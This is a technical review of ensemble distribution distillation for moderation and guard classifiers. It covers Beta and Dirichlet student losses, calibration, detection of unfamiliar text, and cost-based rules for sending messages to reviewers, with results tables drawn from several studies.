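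The variance formula implies that the fraction r predicted by the second head described above equals 1 / (α + β + 1), so a verdict head and a fraction head together already define a Beta distribution. The two designs differ in training, where the auxiliary loss fits the average and the variance directly, while distribution distillation fits the likelihood.

### Temperature annealing

Likelihood training starts badly if the student's initial distribution is far from the teachers' scores. Teachers usually give scores close to 0 or 1 on their training data, while an untrained student puts little probability near those values. Malinin and colleagues therefore start by softening both the teachers' scores and the student's distribution with a temperature T. They apply T to each teacher's output as in ordinary distillation, and calculate the student's parameters from its logits z as exp(z / T).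 They then gradually lower T to 1, which restores the teachers' original disagreement.

Input B shows the effect. If the student's raw outputs start near 0, both parameters start near 1. At a temperature of 2, the softened scores are about 0.81 and 0.22, and the Beta distribution with the same average and variance has parameters of 1.10 and 0.81, which are close to the starting values. At a temperature of 1, the parameters must fall to 0.18 and 0.12. In their image experiments, Malinin and colleagues found annealing essential for good training.

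### Results on images

Malinin and colleagues distilled an ensemble of 100 networks on each of three image datasets. The table compares their method, distribution distillation, with a single network, the ensemble, and ordinary distillation, which trains on the ensemble's average prediction. The detection rows give the area under the ROC curve, in percent, for telling ordinary test images from photographs of scenes that the models had not trained on. These rows use knowledge uncertainty for the ensemble and distribution distillation, and total uncertainty for the other two models, which have no separate measure of disagreement.

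| Test | Single network | Ensemble | Ordinary distillation | Distribution distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, CIFAR-10 | 8.0% | 6.2% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| Error rate, CIFAR-100 | 30.4% | 26.3% | 28.0% | 27.9% |
| Error rate, TinyImageNet | 41.8% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 37.6% |
| Detection, CIFAR-10 | 91.3 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 92.2 |
| Detection, CIFAR-100 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 73.8 | 83.8 |
| Detection, TinyImageNet | 67.5 | 69.3 | 68.7 | 70.4 |

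On CIFAR-10, distribution distillation kept 39% of the ensemble's accuracy gain over a single network, compared with 72% for ordinary distillation. On the other two datasets, distribution distillation was slightly more accurate than ordinary distillation.

The benefit of preserving disagreement is clearer in the detection results, especially on CIFAR-100. Adding unlabelled images from another dataset to the transfer set raised the CIFAR-100 detection score from 83.8 to 86.5.

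The researchers also tested whether uncertainty identifies a model's mistakes, ranking predictions by confidence in the most likely class. Distribution distillation scored 0.5 to 0.9 points higher than ordinary distillation on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 100. Because the ranking was based on confidence, this test doesn't show that the disagreement output helps to find errors.

The students' uncertainties were close to the ensemble's on familiar images and consistently higher on unfamiliar ones, but they separated the two groups at least as well as the ensemble's did. Malinin and colleagues attribute the higher values to ensemble predictions that don't follow a Dirichlet distribution. An operator who sets a threshold on the ensemble's disagreement would have to set a new one for the student.

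### Parameters for input B

The average and variance of the teachers' scores determine a Beta distribution. Rearranging the variance formula gives the sum of its parameters:

α + β = q · (1 − q) / v − 1

For B, α + β is 0.24 / 0.184 − 1, or about 0.31. Dividing that sum in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4 gives α ≈ 0.18 and β ≈ 0.12. Both are well below 1, so the curve is U-shaped, as it should be when some teachers are confident that a message is harmful and others are confident that it isn't.

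Some implementations don't allow such a curve. They add 1 to each parameter, which makes training more stable but keeps both above 1. With an average of 0.60, the smallest parameters that satisfy this limit are 1.5 and 1, which give a variance of

0.24 / (2.5 + 1) ≈ 0.069

The student can approach this value but not exceed it, so it can predict at most 37% of the teachers' variance, no matter how large the student is or how long it trains.

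Likelihood training introduces another error, because the curve that makes the teachers' scores most likely generally has a different average and variance from the scores themselves. The table gives the best result under each condition:

| Distribution for input B | α, β | Verdict | Variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five teachers | none | 0.60 | 0.184 | 0.645 bits |
| Beta with the same average and variance | 0.18, 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.184 | 0.711 bits |
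| Beta with the highest likelihood | 0.57, 0.42 | 0.575 | 0.123 | 0.442 bits |
| Average of 0.60, parameters of at least 1 | 1.5, 1 | 0.60 | 0.069 | 0.232 bits |
| Highest likelihood, parameters of at least 1 | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.279 bits |

Even without the limit, a student that minimises the likelihood loss perfectly would predict only two thirds of the variance. With the limit, the loss is lowest at the flat curve, which understates the disagreement and lowers the verdict from 0.60 to 0.50, the usual threshold. Training directly on the average and variance is therefore safer for an ensemble whose members often confidently disagree, provided the parameters can fall below 1.

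### Distilling language-model classifiers

In the most relevant experiment on text, the teachers and students are all versions of Mistral 7B, a large language model, used as classifiers. Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, call their method evidential because the sum of a student's Dirichlet parameters represents the amount of evidence behind its prediction.

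One kind of teacher runs the model on the same question with several prompts and gives each prompt a learned weight. The other, called Laplace, samples many versions of the small matrices that LoRA adds to the model. Both ensembles consist of variations on a single base model.

The loss is the same likelihood as before, but with a weighted average over the teacher predictions instead of a plain one. The parameters are α = 1 + softplus(z₁) and β = 1 + softplus(z₂). Because softplus(z) = ln(1 + exp(z)) is always positive, both parameters exceed 1, so the student can't form the U-shaped curve that input B requires.

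Nemani and colleagues compared this student with a plain softmax student, which learned only the teachers' average prediction. The table shows the results with the prompt-based teacher, with accuracy followed by calibration error. The last column shows how much faster the evidential student ran than its teacher.

| Task | Teacher | Evidential student | Softmax student | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
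| Is an Amazon review positive? | 95.9%, 0.021 | 95.8%, 0.011 | 95.7%, 0.013 | 17 times |
| Is a film review positive? | 95.5%, 0.029 | 95.4%, 0.017 | 95.2%, 0.025 | 14 times |
| Is a YouTube comment spam? | 87.5%, 0.031 | 90.0%, 0.097 | 89.2%, 0.015 | 11 times |
| Which of ten topics is a question about? | 59.3%, 0.194 | 61.0%, 0.042 | 60.9%, 0.123 | 36 times |

The speed-up comes from replacing many runs of a model with one run of a model of the same size. A smaller student would save more time but might lose more accuracy.

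The two students were almost equally accurate. The evidential student was better calibrated on three tasks but much worse on spam, the task most like content moderation, possibly because of the limits on its parameters. On the spam test, α + β was always between 2 and 12, and each parameter must exceed 1, so every score had to be between about 0.08 and 0.92. To score a message at 0.01, such a student needs a β of at least 99, and so a raw output of about 98. If the parameters were exponentials of the raw outputs, a difference of 4.6 between the outputs would be enough. Safety classifiers need accurate scores close to 0 because most traffic is harmless.

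With the Laplace teacher, the softmax student's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the evidential student's on every task, and its calibration was better on three of the four. The differences in calibration were small, at most 0.009. These results give an operator who needs only a verdict and a well-calibrated score little reason to prefer the evidential student.

### Good calibration without disagreement

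Nemani and colleagues also trained students whose parameters always summed to five times the number of classes. With two classes, α + β is always 10, and the variance is q · (1 − q) / 11. The variance depends only on the score q, so two messages with the same score always have the same apparent disagreement.

These students nevertheless had lower calibration errors than the unrestricted version on film reviews and spam, in single runs with the Laplace teacher. Developers therefore can't use calibration to tell whether a student has preserved disagreement. They have to compare the predicted spread with the teachers' spread on held-out text.

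The experiment on unfamiliar text raises a similar concern. The researchers trained the models on Amazon reviews with the prompt-based teacher and measured how well uncertainty separated those reviews from other texts. The values are areas under the ROC curve:

| Unfamiliar text | Teacher, knowledge uncertainty | Evidential student, knowledge uncertainty | Evidential student, data uncertainty | Softmax student, total uncertainty |
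|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| YouTube comments | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Yahoo questions | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The evidential student detected unfamiliar text at least as well as its teacher, but it can't have learned to do better from the teacher's scores alone. Nemani and colleagues attribute the improvement to side effects of the Dirichlet output and of stopping training early. The Yahoo questions are also an easier test, because they have ten classes instead of two and their entropies fall in a different range.

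The student also divided its uncertainty differently from the teacher. On YouTube comments, average knowledge uncertainty fell from 0.08 in the teacher to 0.03 in the student, while data uncertainty rose from 0.17 to 0.57. The student therefore represented conflicts between predictions mostly as ambiguity in the text. The lower limit on its parameters would produce this kind of shift, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. An operator could still use the total uncertainty as a warning, but the division into two kinds would be misleading.

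### Extreme scores

The likelihood loss contains the logarithms of p and 1 − p, one of which becomes very large in magnitude when the score p is close to 0 or 1. If one of the three teachers that score input B at 0.95 gave it 0.99999 instead, the average score would rise only from 0.60 to 0.61, but the mean of the most likely Beta distribution would rise from 0.575 to about 0.66.

The same problem affects harmless messages. The slope of the loss for the raw output z₁ is

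α · [ψ(α) − ψ(α + β) − average of ln pₘ]

If a student starts with both parameters at 1 and every teacher scores a message at 0.0001, this slope is about 8.2. The slope for z₂, which represents the harmless class, is about −1.0. If the teachers' scores fall to 0.000001, the slope for z₁ rises to 12.8, although no operator would treat the two scores differently. Much of the training therefore goes into fitting tiny probabilities.

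Developers can reduce this effect by limiting the teachers' scores to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999. The range must include every threshold the operator might use. Calibrating the teachers first also helps.

### Proxy targets for many classes

The problem becomes much worse with many classes, because nearly all of them have tiny probabilities. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales, 2021) analyses a teacher that gives 0.9999 to one class and divides the rest equally among the others. With 1,000 classes and all the student's parameters at 1, the slope has a magnitude of about 7.5 for the likely class and 8.6 for each of the 999 others. The likely class therefore accounts for less than 0.1% of the total, compared with half under the ordinary cross-entropy loss. In their large experiments, the researchers couldn't get students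 to start converging with the original likelihood loss.

Their remedy is to convert the teachers' predictions into one target distribution before training, called a proxy. For two classes, its parameters are

s = 1 / (2 · R), α* = p̄ · s + 1, β* = (1 − p̄) · s + 1

R is the average KL divergence from the ensemble's average to each teacher, measured with natural logarithms, so s is smaller when the teachers disagree more. The student then minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(student ‖ proxy), because forward KL has the same problem with unlikely classes as the original loss. Adding 1 to both the student's and the proxy's parameters makes the gradients more stable.

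On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the ensemble was 79.0% accurate, the proxy-trained student 77.1%, ordinary distillation 77.0% and a single network 75.9%. The ensemble's disagreement scored 62.7 at detecting a difficult set of unfamiliar images, where 50 is chance. The proxies calculated from the ensemble scored 62.9, but the student scored 53.2. In this test, summarising the predictions as a Dirichlet distribution lost almost nothing, and nearly all the loss arose when the student predicted that distribution from the image.

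In translation, where the model chooses among 40,000 pieces of text at each step, the student translated slightly better than one trained by ordinary distillation. Its disagreement signal scored 70.9 at detecting German input to a system meant for English, compared with 82.4 for the ensemble. Its total uncertainty scored 38.3, worse than chance, so a student that predicted only the teachers' average would have missed the German input.

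A guard with one harmfulness score has only two classes and doesn't need this remedy to converge. The added 1s can even distort its outputs. For input B, s is about 0.72, so the parameters are 1.43 and 1.29, the verdict is 0.53 and the variance is 0.067. Developers can recover the verdict of 0.60 and a variance of 0.14 by subtracting the 1s before reading the student's outputs.

### A proxy-trained student in conversation

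In *Uncertainty Measures in Neural Belief Tracking*, van Niekerk, Malinin and colleagues (2021) applied the proxy loss to systems that help users find hotels and restaurants. In these systems, a belief tracker estimates what the user wants, such as the price range, and a separate program decides how to respond. The researchers trained ten trackers on random subsets of the data and distilled them into one.

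| Tracker | Turns with every detail correct | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 51.1% | 15.1% |
| Ensemble | 52.0% | 6.8% |
| Ordinary distillation | 52.3% | 7.5% |
| Distribution distillation | 51.2% | 7.1% |

Distribution distillation kept most of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in accuracy. A single tracker took about 78 milliseconds per turn, and the ensemble took 768.

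The researchers then gave the uncertainty estimates to the program that chooses the response and ran a trial with about 550 conversations per system. With the distribution-distilled tracker, users rated 66.3% of conversations successful when the program received no uncertainty estimates, and 71.6% when it received confidence and knowledge uncertainty. With the ordinarily distilled tracker, confidence and total uncertainty raised the success rate from 64.1% to 68.3%.

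Predicted disagreement can therefore be useful in a text system even if the tracker's accuracy hardly improves. Its advantage over total uncertainty is less clear, because the distribution-distilled system was already ahead without any uncertainty estimates. With simulated users, total uncertainty from ordinary distillation gave the higher success rate (86.8% compared with 85.2%).

### Teachers that agree too closely

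As with separate heads, the student has little disagreement to learn from if the teachers have memorised their training data. *Self-Distribution Distillation* (Fathullah and Gales, 2022) makes the same point about distribution distillation from large, overconfident image networks.

Close agreement also makes the likelihood loss unstable. If all five teachers score a message at exactly 0.60, as with input A, a narrower curve always fits better, and the loss keeps falling as α and β grow. With α = 600 and β = 400, the variance is already 0.0002. Developers can set an upper limit on α + β, because smaller variances make no practical difference.

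Developers who have no fresh text for the transfer set can alter the training data. *Real-Time Uncertainty Estimation in Computer Vision via Uncertainty-Aware Distribution Distillation* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) changed the brightness and colours of training images when training the student, but not the teacher. The teacher's predictions on the altered images were closer to its predictions on new ones, and the student's uncertainty estimates improved. Paraphrasing might do the same for text, but a paraphrase can change whether a message is harmful, so developers should run the teachers on the new wording instead of reusing their old scores.

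Fathullah and Gales train one network instead of an ensemble. They add random noise before its last layer to produce several teacher predictions, and they train a student output in the same network to predict the distribution of those predictions. The student's term has a small constant weight in the total loss. Because the disagreement comes from noise, it reflects only how sensitive one network is and can't reproduce the disagreement between guards trained on different data.

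### A normal distribution over logits

The Beta distribution isn't the only option. A student can instead predict a normal distribution over the teachers' logits zₘ, with average μ and standard deviation σ:

L = (1/M) · Σ (zₘ − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ

This loss is lowest when μ and σ² equal the average and variance of the teachers' logits. For B, these are 0.76 and 7.15. Converted back into probabilities, the curve has two peaks, one near 0 and one near 1, with an average score of 0.59 and a variance of 0.12. The student can therefore represent disagreement between teachers without any parameter below 1, although it still understates the variance of their scores.

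There is no exact formula for the converted average and variance, so Shen and colleagues estimate them by drawing 50 samples from the predicted distribution. This takes little time because only the final conversion is repeated. They found this much more stable than using a Dirichlet distribution when labelling regions of images. They also added the ordinary loss on human labels, with a weight of 1, because training on the teachers' samples alone sometimes made predictions worse.

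*A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation* tested a similar student on CIFAR-10. The student's calibration on distorted images was comparable to the ensemble's, but it was slightly less accurate on undistorted images than a student trained by ordinary distillation. *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* (2023) applies the logit approach to translation and similar tasks, where knowledge uncertainty has to be approximated because there are too many possible outputs to list. A classifier with two outcomes avoids that problem, but extreme scores still have large logits, so developers should limit them here too.

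### Guards with several categories

A single Dirichlet distribution over the categories of harm would be wrong for guards that score each category separately. It assumes that each message belongs to exactly one category and that the scores add up to 1, but a threat can count as both harassment and violence, and a harmless message belongs to no category.

A better design gives each category its own Beta distribution and sums the loss over the categories. A guard with 13 categories then needs 26 outputs, two for each. Each distribution has only two classes, which avoids the convergence problem with many classes. If some teachers lack a category, developers can leave those teachers out of that category's loss. No published study appears to have tested this design on a guard model.

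In most categories, most messages score close to 0, so the earlier remedies for extreme scores and rare harmful examples apply to each category.

Separate distributions also don't capture connections between categories. Suppose that two of five teachers flag a message for both harassment and violence, and the other three flag it for neither. In another case, two teachers flag only harassment, two flag only violence, and one flags neither. In both cases, 40% of the teachers flag each category, so the category distributions can't distinguish the two cases. But the share of teachers that flag the message for any reason is 40% in the first case and 80% in the second.

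To preserve this difference, developers can add a Beta distribution for the overall score, using each teacher's highest category score as the target. The guard then has 28 outputs, which require about 115,000 weights with linear heads of the size described in the previous section. Separate heads for five teachers require about 266,000. Both are negligible, so the choice depends on whether the operator needs to know which teacher disagreed with the others.

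## Testing the student's disagreement score and using it to escalate

A student's disagreement score should match the teachers' disagreement on new text and improve decisions about escalation, which means sending an input to a stronger model or a person instead of deciding immediately. A score can do one without the other, so developers should test both. Each test should compare the score with a simple baseline, the distance of the student's harm probability from 0.5. Any classifier provides that distance, so a disagreement score that does no better isn't worth the extra training.

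### Comparing the rankings

Developers can run the teachers and the student on held-out text and check whether both rank the inputs similarly by disagreement. Gillis and colleagues compare uncertainty scores with Spearman's rank correlation, described in the previous section, and with Kendall's, which compares pairs of inputs:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

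Even a very good student is unlikely to reach a correlation of 1, because a few teachers give only a rough estimate of disagreement. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) ranked genetic sequences by the spread of ten networks' predictions, then ranked them again using only five of the ten. Kendall's correlation between the two rankings was 0.90, so about 95% of pairs kept their order. Two separate groups of five would probably agree less, because they would share no networks. Developers can estimate the limit for their own ensemble by training a second set of teachers with different random seeds and correlating the two sets' disagreement.

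On ordinary traffic, a rank correlation between the student's and the teachers' disagreement scores mostly reflects harmless messages on which the teachers barely differ. A more useful test is how well the student's score identifies inputs on which the teachers split, for example those where at least one teacher's label differs from the others. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is then the probability that a random split input gets a higher score than a random unanimous one.

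### Why the baseline matters

A student can do well on this test without having learned anything about disagreement, because the variance is at most q · (1 − q) and so tends to be larger when the average score q is near 0.5.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 messages. All five teachers score 900 of them at 0.01. Another 50 resemble input A from the earlier example, which every teacher scores at 0.60. The last 50 resemble input B, which also averages 0.60, but with sharp disagreement among the teachers. A student that predicts only the average score, q, could report q · (1 − q) as its disagreement score. This score's AUROC for finding the messages the teachers disagree on would be 0.97, because it ranks them above the 900 harmless ones. Among the 100 messages that average 0.60, its AUROC would be 0.50, no better than chance.

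To rule this out, developers can repeat the test within narrow bands of the harm score, such as 0.55 to 0.65. They can also test the fraction r from the previous section, which is the variance divided by q · (1 − q) and separates A from B. The students whose two parameters always sum to 10 would fail this second test because they give every message the same r.

With two classes, the score's distance from 0.5, its entropy, and the probability of the more likely class all give the same ranking of inputs from most to least uncertain. That probability is called the softmax response, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces its use as a baseline to papers from 2016 and 2017.

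Matching the teachers' total uncertainty also doesn't show that a student has learned their disagreement. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) reports that students closely matched their teacher's entropy on several simple classification tasks, even though each student learned only from a single teacher's hard labels and so had no disagreement to learn.

### Tests on shifted text

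Developers should repeat these tests on text from another source, period or language, and have the teachers score that text too. Without the teachers' scores, developers can see whether the student's disagreement score rises, but not whether it rises on the inputs where the teachers disagree.

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, built a benchmark with a realistic shift between training and test data. Classifiers train on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages (9.6% toxic), then classify comments from about 50 news sites (2.5% toxic). The topics, vocabulary and share of toxic comments all change, so both ranking and calibration can get worse.

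Recognising that a text comes from an unfamiliar source is a separate test, and it needs the same baseline. In the test on unfamiliar text by Nemani and colleagues, the evidential student's knowledge uncertainty was never a better signal than its total uncertainty:

| Unfamiliar text | Knowledge uncertainty | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| YouTube comments | 0.90 | 0.96 |
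| Yahoo questions | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The values are AUROCs. For the two-class texts in the first two rows, ranking by total uncertainty is the same as ranking by distance from 0.5.

### Errors that remain after review

Another test is to set aside the inputs with the highest uncertainty and measure the error rate on the rest. The share of inputs that the classifier still decides is called the coverage. Plotting the error rate against coverage gives a risk–coverage curve, and a smaller area under it is better.

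Disagreement often performs worse than the baseline here. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) reports that the probability of the most likely class worked better than mutual information on CIFAR-100 images. Mutual information misses errors on ambiguous inputs such as A. If A's score of 0.60 is calibrated, flagging inputs like it is wrong 40% of the time.

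*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) describes a similar result for medical models that interpret chest X-rays. The entropy of a single model detected its errors with an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.751 for an ensemble. When at most 5% of the answers were allowed to be wrong, the single model could answer 88.5% of cases and the ensemble 23.8%. These results compare two systems rather than two scores from one ensemble, so the ensemble may simply have been less accurate.

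Disagreement works better for finding gaps in knowledge. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how far language models' predictions were from those of a stronger reference model in different contexts. For the larger public models, an ensemble's disagreement predicted this distance better than the entropy of one model or a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations. Comparing predictions with the reference model's removes most of the unpredictability of the text itself, which confidence can't separate from ignorance.

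When reviewers can check only a fixed share of messages, Kivlichan and colleagues measure the accuracy of the classifier and reviewers together:

combined accuracy = classifier accuracy + α · RE(α)

Here α is the share of messages sent for review, and RE, the review efficiency, is the share of those that the classifier misclassified. The formula assumes that reviewers are always right. If a classifier is 92% accurate, reviewers check 5% of messages, and the classifier misclassified 40% of those, combined accuracy is 94%. Developers can calculate RE for both the disagreement score and the distance from 0.5, and keep the one with the higher RE.

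In the benchmark, sending reviewers the comments with the highest p · (1 − p) consistently worked better than sending those with the highest toxicity scores. One of the tested systems was an ensemble of ten classifiers, but p was their average score, so the result supports the p · (1 − p) baseline and isn't evidence for a separate disagreement score.

### The cost of leaving, removing and reviewing

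Error rates treat all mistakes alike. Hu's expected cost, introduced earlier, weighs misses against false alarms, and an escalation rule adds the cost of a review. Suppose a missed harm costs 4, a wrong removal costs 1 and a human review costs 0.3, and the reviewer always decides correctly. If p is the probability that a message is harmful, the expected costs are:

| Action | Expected cost | Cost at p = 0.6 |
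|---|---|---|
| Leave the message up | 4 · p | 2.4 |
| Remove it | 1 · (1 − p) | 0.4 |
| Send it for review | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Review is cheapest at 0.6. More generally, the operator should leave messages that score below 0.075, remove those above 0.7, and review the rest.

Inputs A and B both have a probability of 0.6, so the rule sends both for review. The teachers' disagreement about B doesn't appear in any of the three formulas. Disagreement adds nothing to the decision if the probabilities are calibrated, the costs are fixed, and the reviewer is equally reliable on every message.

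The rule also shows a weakness of using distance from 0.5 to choose messages for review. Without reviewers, the operator would remove everything above 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, and the expected loss from an automatic decision is highest at that threshold. The better automatic decision has an expected loss of 0.75 for a message at 0.25, but only 0.4 for a message at 0.6. A reviewer with time for only one of them should take the message at 0.25, although its score is further from 0.5. An operator with calibrated scores and known losses for each type of error should therefore rank messages by the smaller of 4 · p and 1 − p, and a disagreement score has to improve on that ranking as well.

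### When disagreement changes the decision

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best rule for passing an input from one classifier to a more expensive one. The first classifier should pass it on when

P(second is correct) − P(first is correct) > c

where c is the cost of using the second classifier. The first classifier's confidence is enough if it ranks inputs in the same order as this difference. This holds, for example, when the second classifier is equally accurate on every input. Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which confidence can fail: a shift in the data, a second classifier that is good at only some inputs, and noisy labels. Disagreement can be useful in each of them.

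**A shift in the data.** Suppose a new slang term spreads, and the teachers split over messages that use it, as they do over B. If 90% of these messages are harmful despite a harm score of 0.6, removing one has an expected loss of only 0.1, so review is no longer worthwhile. Messages like A, which are harmful 60% of the time, should still go to a reviewer. The operator can detect this difference by fitting a new calibration on both the harm score and the disagreement score. The labeled messages used to fit it should include a random sample of traffic, because escalated messages aren't typical of the rest.

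In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea by training a simple linear model to predict whether a language model's moderation verdict is correct. The linear model's inputs were the probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence, and whether the language model had called the case inconclusive. They didn't include disagreement between classifiers, but it could be added as another input.

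On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the linear model predicted GPT-4o mini's errors with an AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.836 for the best single measure of confidence. For the larger GPT-4o, it improved the AUROC only from 0.905 to 0.906. On a dataset of videos, the linear model helped with some language models but not others.

Bachar and colleagues report that for GPT-4o mini, the cost of errors and reviews fell from $132 with the best confidence measure to $38 with a linear model. However, their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, because it leaves out the cost of the error and then subtracts that cost again. When I recalculate from the published figures and count the benefit once, the costs are about $219 with the confidence measure and $123 with the linear model, while accepting every verdict without review would cost $127. The linear model was still much better than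 confidence alone, but at these prices it saved little compared with no review. A review cost 64% as much as an error, so it was worthwhile only for verdicts that were probably wrong.

**A reviewer who can resolve only some uncertainty.** Suppose the operator can also consult a stronger model at a cost of 0.1. It knows the slang that divides the teachers on B, and would give that message a score of either 0.95 or 0.075, with chances of 60% and 40%. The operator would then remove the message at an expected cost of 0.05 or leave it up at a cost of 0.3. The total for B is

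0.1 + 0.6 · 0.05 + 0.4 · 0.3 = 0.25

which is less than the 0.3 for a human review. For A, the stronger model would still answer 0.6, because the message itself is ambiguous. The operator would pay 0.1 and then need a human review anyway, for a total of 0.4. B should therefore go to the stronger model and A directly to a person, although both have the same harm probability.

Bachar and colleagues make a related distinction with a prompt that lets the language model answer either that the evidence is inconclusive, perhaps because a transcript is missing, or that the policy doesn't cover the case. Inconclusive cases go to senior reviewers, while cases the policy doesn't cover lead to a policy change or further training. An operator can't make this distinction from a disagreement score without knowing which policy each teacher follows.

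The rule above assumes that a reviewer finds the correct answer, but some messages have no agreed answer. Suppose 60% of users consider a message harmful, and the operator counts a decision as wrong if a randomly chosen user would disagree with it. A reviewer drawn from the same public would call the message harmful with a probability of 60%. Review then has an expected loss of 1.5, made up of 0.3 for the review itself and 1.2 for decisions that the chosen user would reject. Removing the message has an expected loss of 0.4. The operator may still want a person to be accountable for such decisions, but review would not reduce errors. Finding these messages requires a signal that predicts disagreement among people.

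### Human disagreement and costly decisions

In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested whether one signal can find both contested messages and decisions with serious consequences. The study used 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a dataset that records the share of human raters who called each comment toxic. Most came from a sample with extra contested comments, and about 25,000 came from a random sample.

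The main classifier was a commercial model that Yadav calls System One. It returns probabilities instead of text and costs $0.000025 per comment. It answered ten yes-or-no questions about each comment. One was whether the comment was toxic, six covered types of toxicity such as threats and insults, and three covered sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person.

Yadav compared two uncertainty signals for identifying the quarter of comments on which the raters disagreed most. Native confidence measures how close the main toxicity score is to 0.5. Decomposition-spread is the average entropy of the answers about the six types of toxicity.

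The AUROC for finding these comments was 0.46 with native confidence, slightly worse than chance, and 0.75 with the spread over the six questions. System One scored one sarcastic comment at 0.96, although only 30% of raters had called it toxic. Its answers about particular types of toxicity were less certain, and the spread reflected this.

The choice of questions mattered. The three questions about sarcasm, coded language and targets gave an AUROC of 0.52, while every set of three toxicity types did better, with an average of 0.72. On 7,599 comments from a hate-speech dataset, the AUROC for the spread over toxicity types also fell to 0.52. Yadav attributes this drop to the change from toxicity to hate speech, since the questions no longer matched what raters disagreed about.

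Classifiers built to detect toxicity didn't need the extra questions. The table shows AUROCs for finding contested comments, on 435 comments that all the models scored:

| Model | Native confidence | Spread over questions |
|---|---|---|
| System One | 0.562 | 0.607 |
| gpt-oss-120b, a general language model | 0.582 | 0.663 |
| Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier | 0.748 | 0.681 |
| Detoxify, original version | 0.645 | 0.605 |
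| Detoxify, version trained on Civil Comments | 0.773 | 0.741 |

Native confidence was the better signal for all three specialists. Perspective and the second version of Detoxify had trained on Civil Comments, which probably helped them, but the original Detoxify had not. A student distilled from specialist classifiers may therefore already give contested messages scores near 0.5.

The result reversed when the aim was to reduce costs. Yadav set the cost of a missed harm at 5, a wrong removal at 1 and a review at 0.5, and measured the area under a curve of cost against coverage, where lower is better:

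| Signal for choosing which comments to escalate | Area |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the raters' views | 0.417 |
| Native confidence | 0.504 |
| Expected cost, from recalibrated scores | 0.505 |
| Spread over questions | 0.542 |
| Random choice | 0.546 |
| Distance from 0.5, from recalibrated scores | 0.554 |

The spread was hardly better than random choice because contested comments aren't the ones where automatic decisions have the highest expected loss. If half the raters consider a comment toxic, removing it has an expected loss of 0.5, the same as a review. The expected loss of automatic decisions is highest near a toxicity probability of 1/6, where an operator without reviewers would switch from leaving comments up to removing them.

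Native confidence did well mostly by coincidence. System One is badly calibrated. When it scores a comment 0.5, only about 24% of raters consider the comment toxic, so scores near 0.5 happen to be close to the threshold of 1/6. After recalibration, choosing comments by their distance from 0.5 did worse than choosing at random. Native confidence performed best with 12 of the 15 combinations of costs that Yadav tried, including all those in which a miss cost at least three times as much as a wrong removal. With calibrated scores, ranking by expected cost is safer because it doesn't depend on this coincidence.

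The spread in this study differs from disagreement between teachers. It is the average entropy of one model's answers to six different questions, so it is high when the individual answers are uncertain, even if they are all equal. Teachers that confidently disagree, as on B, have low average entropy. The study is strong evidence that identifying contested messages and identifying high-stakes decisions require different signals, but it doesn't show that a distilled disagreement score would identify either.

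### Comparing the reasons for a verdict

In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) used a panel of five classifiers, all copies of GPT-5.4 Nano with different instructions. The instructions emphasised either preventing harm, considering context, following community norms, protecting free expression or applying the law. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove a post and gave its reasons.

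The researchers converted the explanations into vectors and measured their average similarity. They counted the panel as agreeing if at least four copies gave the same verdict. Combining the two measures gives four states. The test used 1,000 posts from a hate-speech dataset that keeps each rater's individual judgement, and the last column shows how much the human raters disagreed, on a scale from 0 to 1:

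| State | Reasons | Verdicts | Posts | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent agreement | Similar | Same | 41 | 0.59 |
| Divergent agreement | Different | Same | 197 | 0.34 |
| Convergent disagreement | Similar | Different | 127 | 0.81 |
| Divergent disagreement | Different | Different | 635 | 0.73 |

People disagreed most about posts for which the copies gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts. Wawer and Chudziak suggest that the copies interpreted these posts the same way but weighed the considerations differently, and that such posts are good candidates for human review. When the reasons differ as well as the verdicts, the cause could instead be missing context or a misunderstanding.

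The four states identified the quarter of posts with the most human disagreement with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.68 for the similarity of the reasons alone and 0.66 for the entropy of the votes. A classifier trained on 200 posts with known human disagreement reached 0.73. The four states' advantage over similarity alone was about the same size when the researchers replaced GPT-5.4 Nano with Claude 4.5 Sonnet or MiniMax M3. It disappeared when all five copies had the same instructions, so the advantage depended on differences in perspective.

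Part of the advantage over vote entropy may exist because votes are coarse. All 762 posts without agreement had a three-to-two split and therefore the same vote entropy. The variance of graded scores could also have separated these posts, but the study didn't test it. It also didn't test whether human reviewers make better decisions when they receive posts chosen this way.

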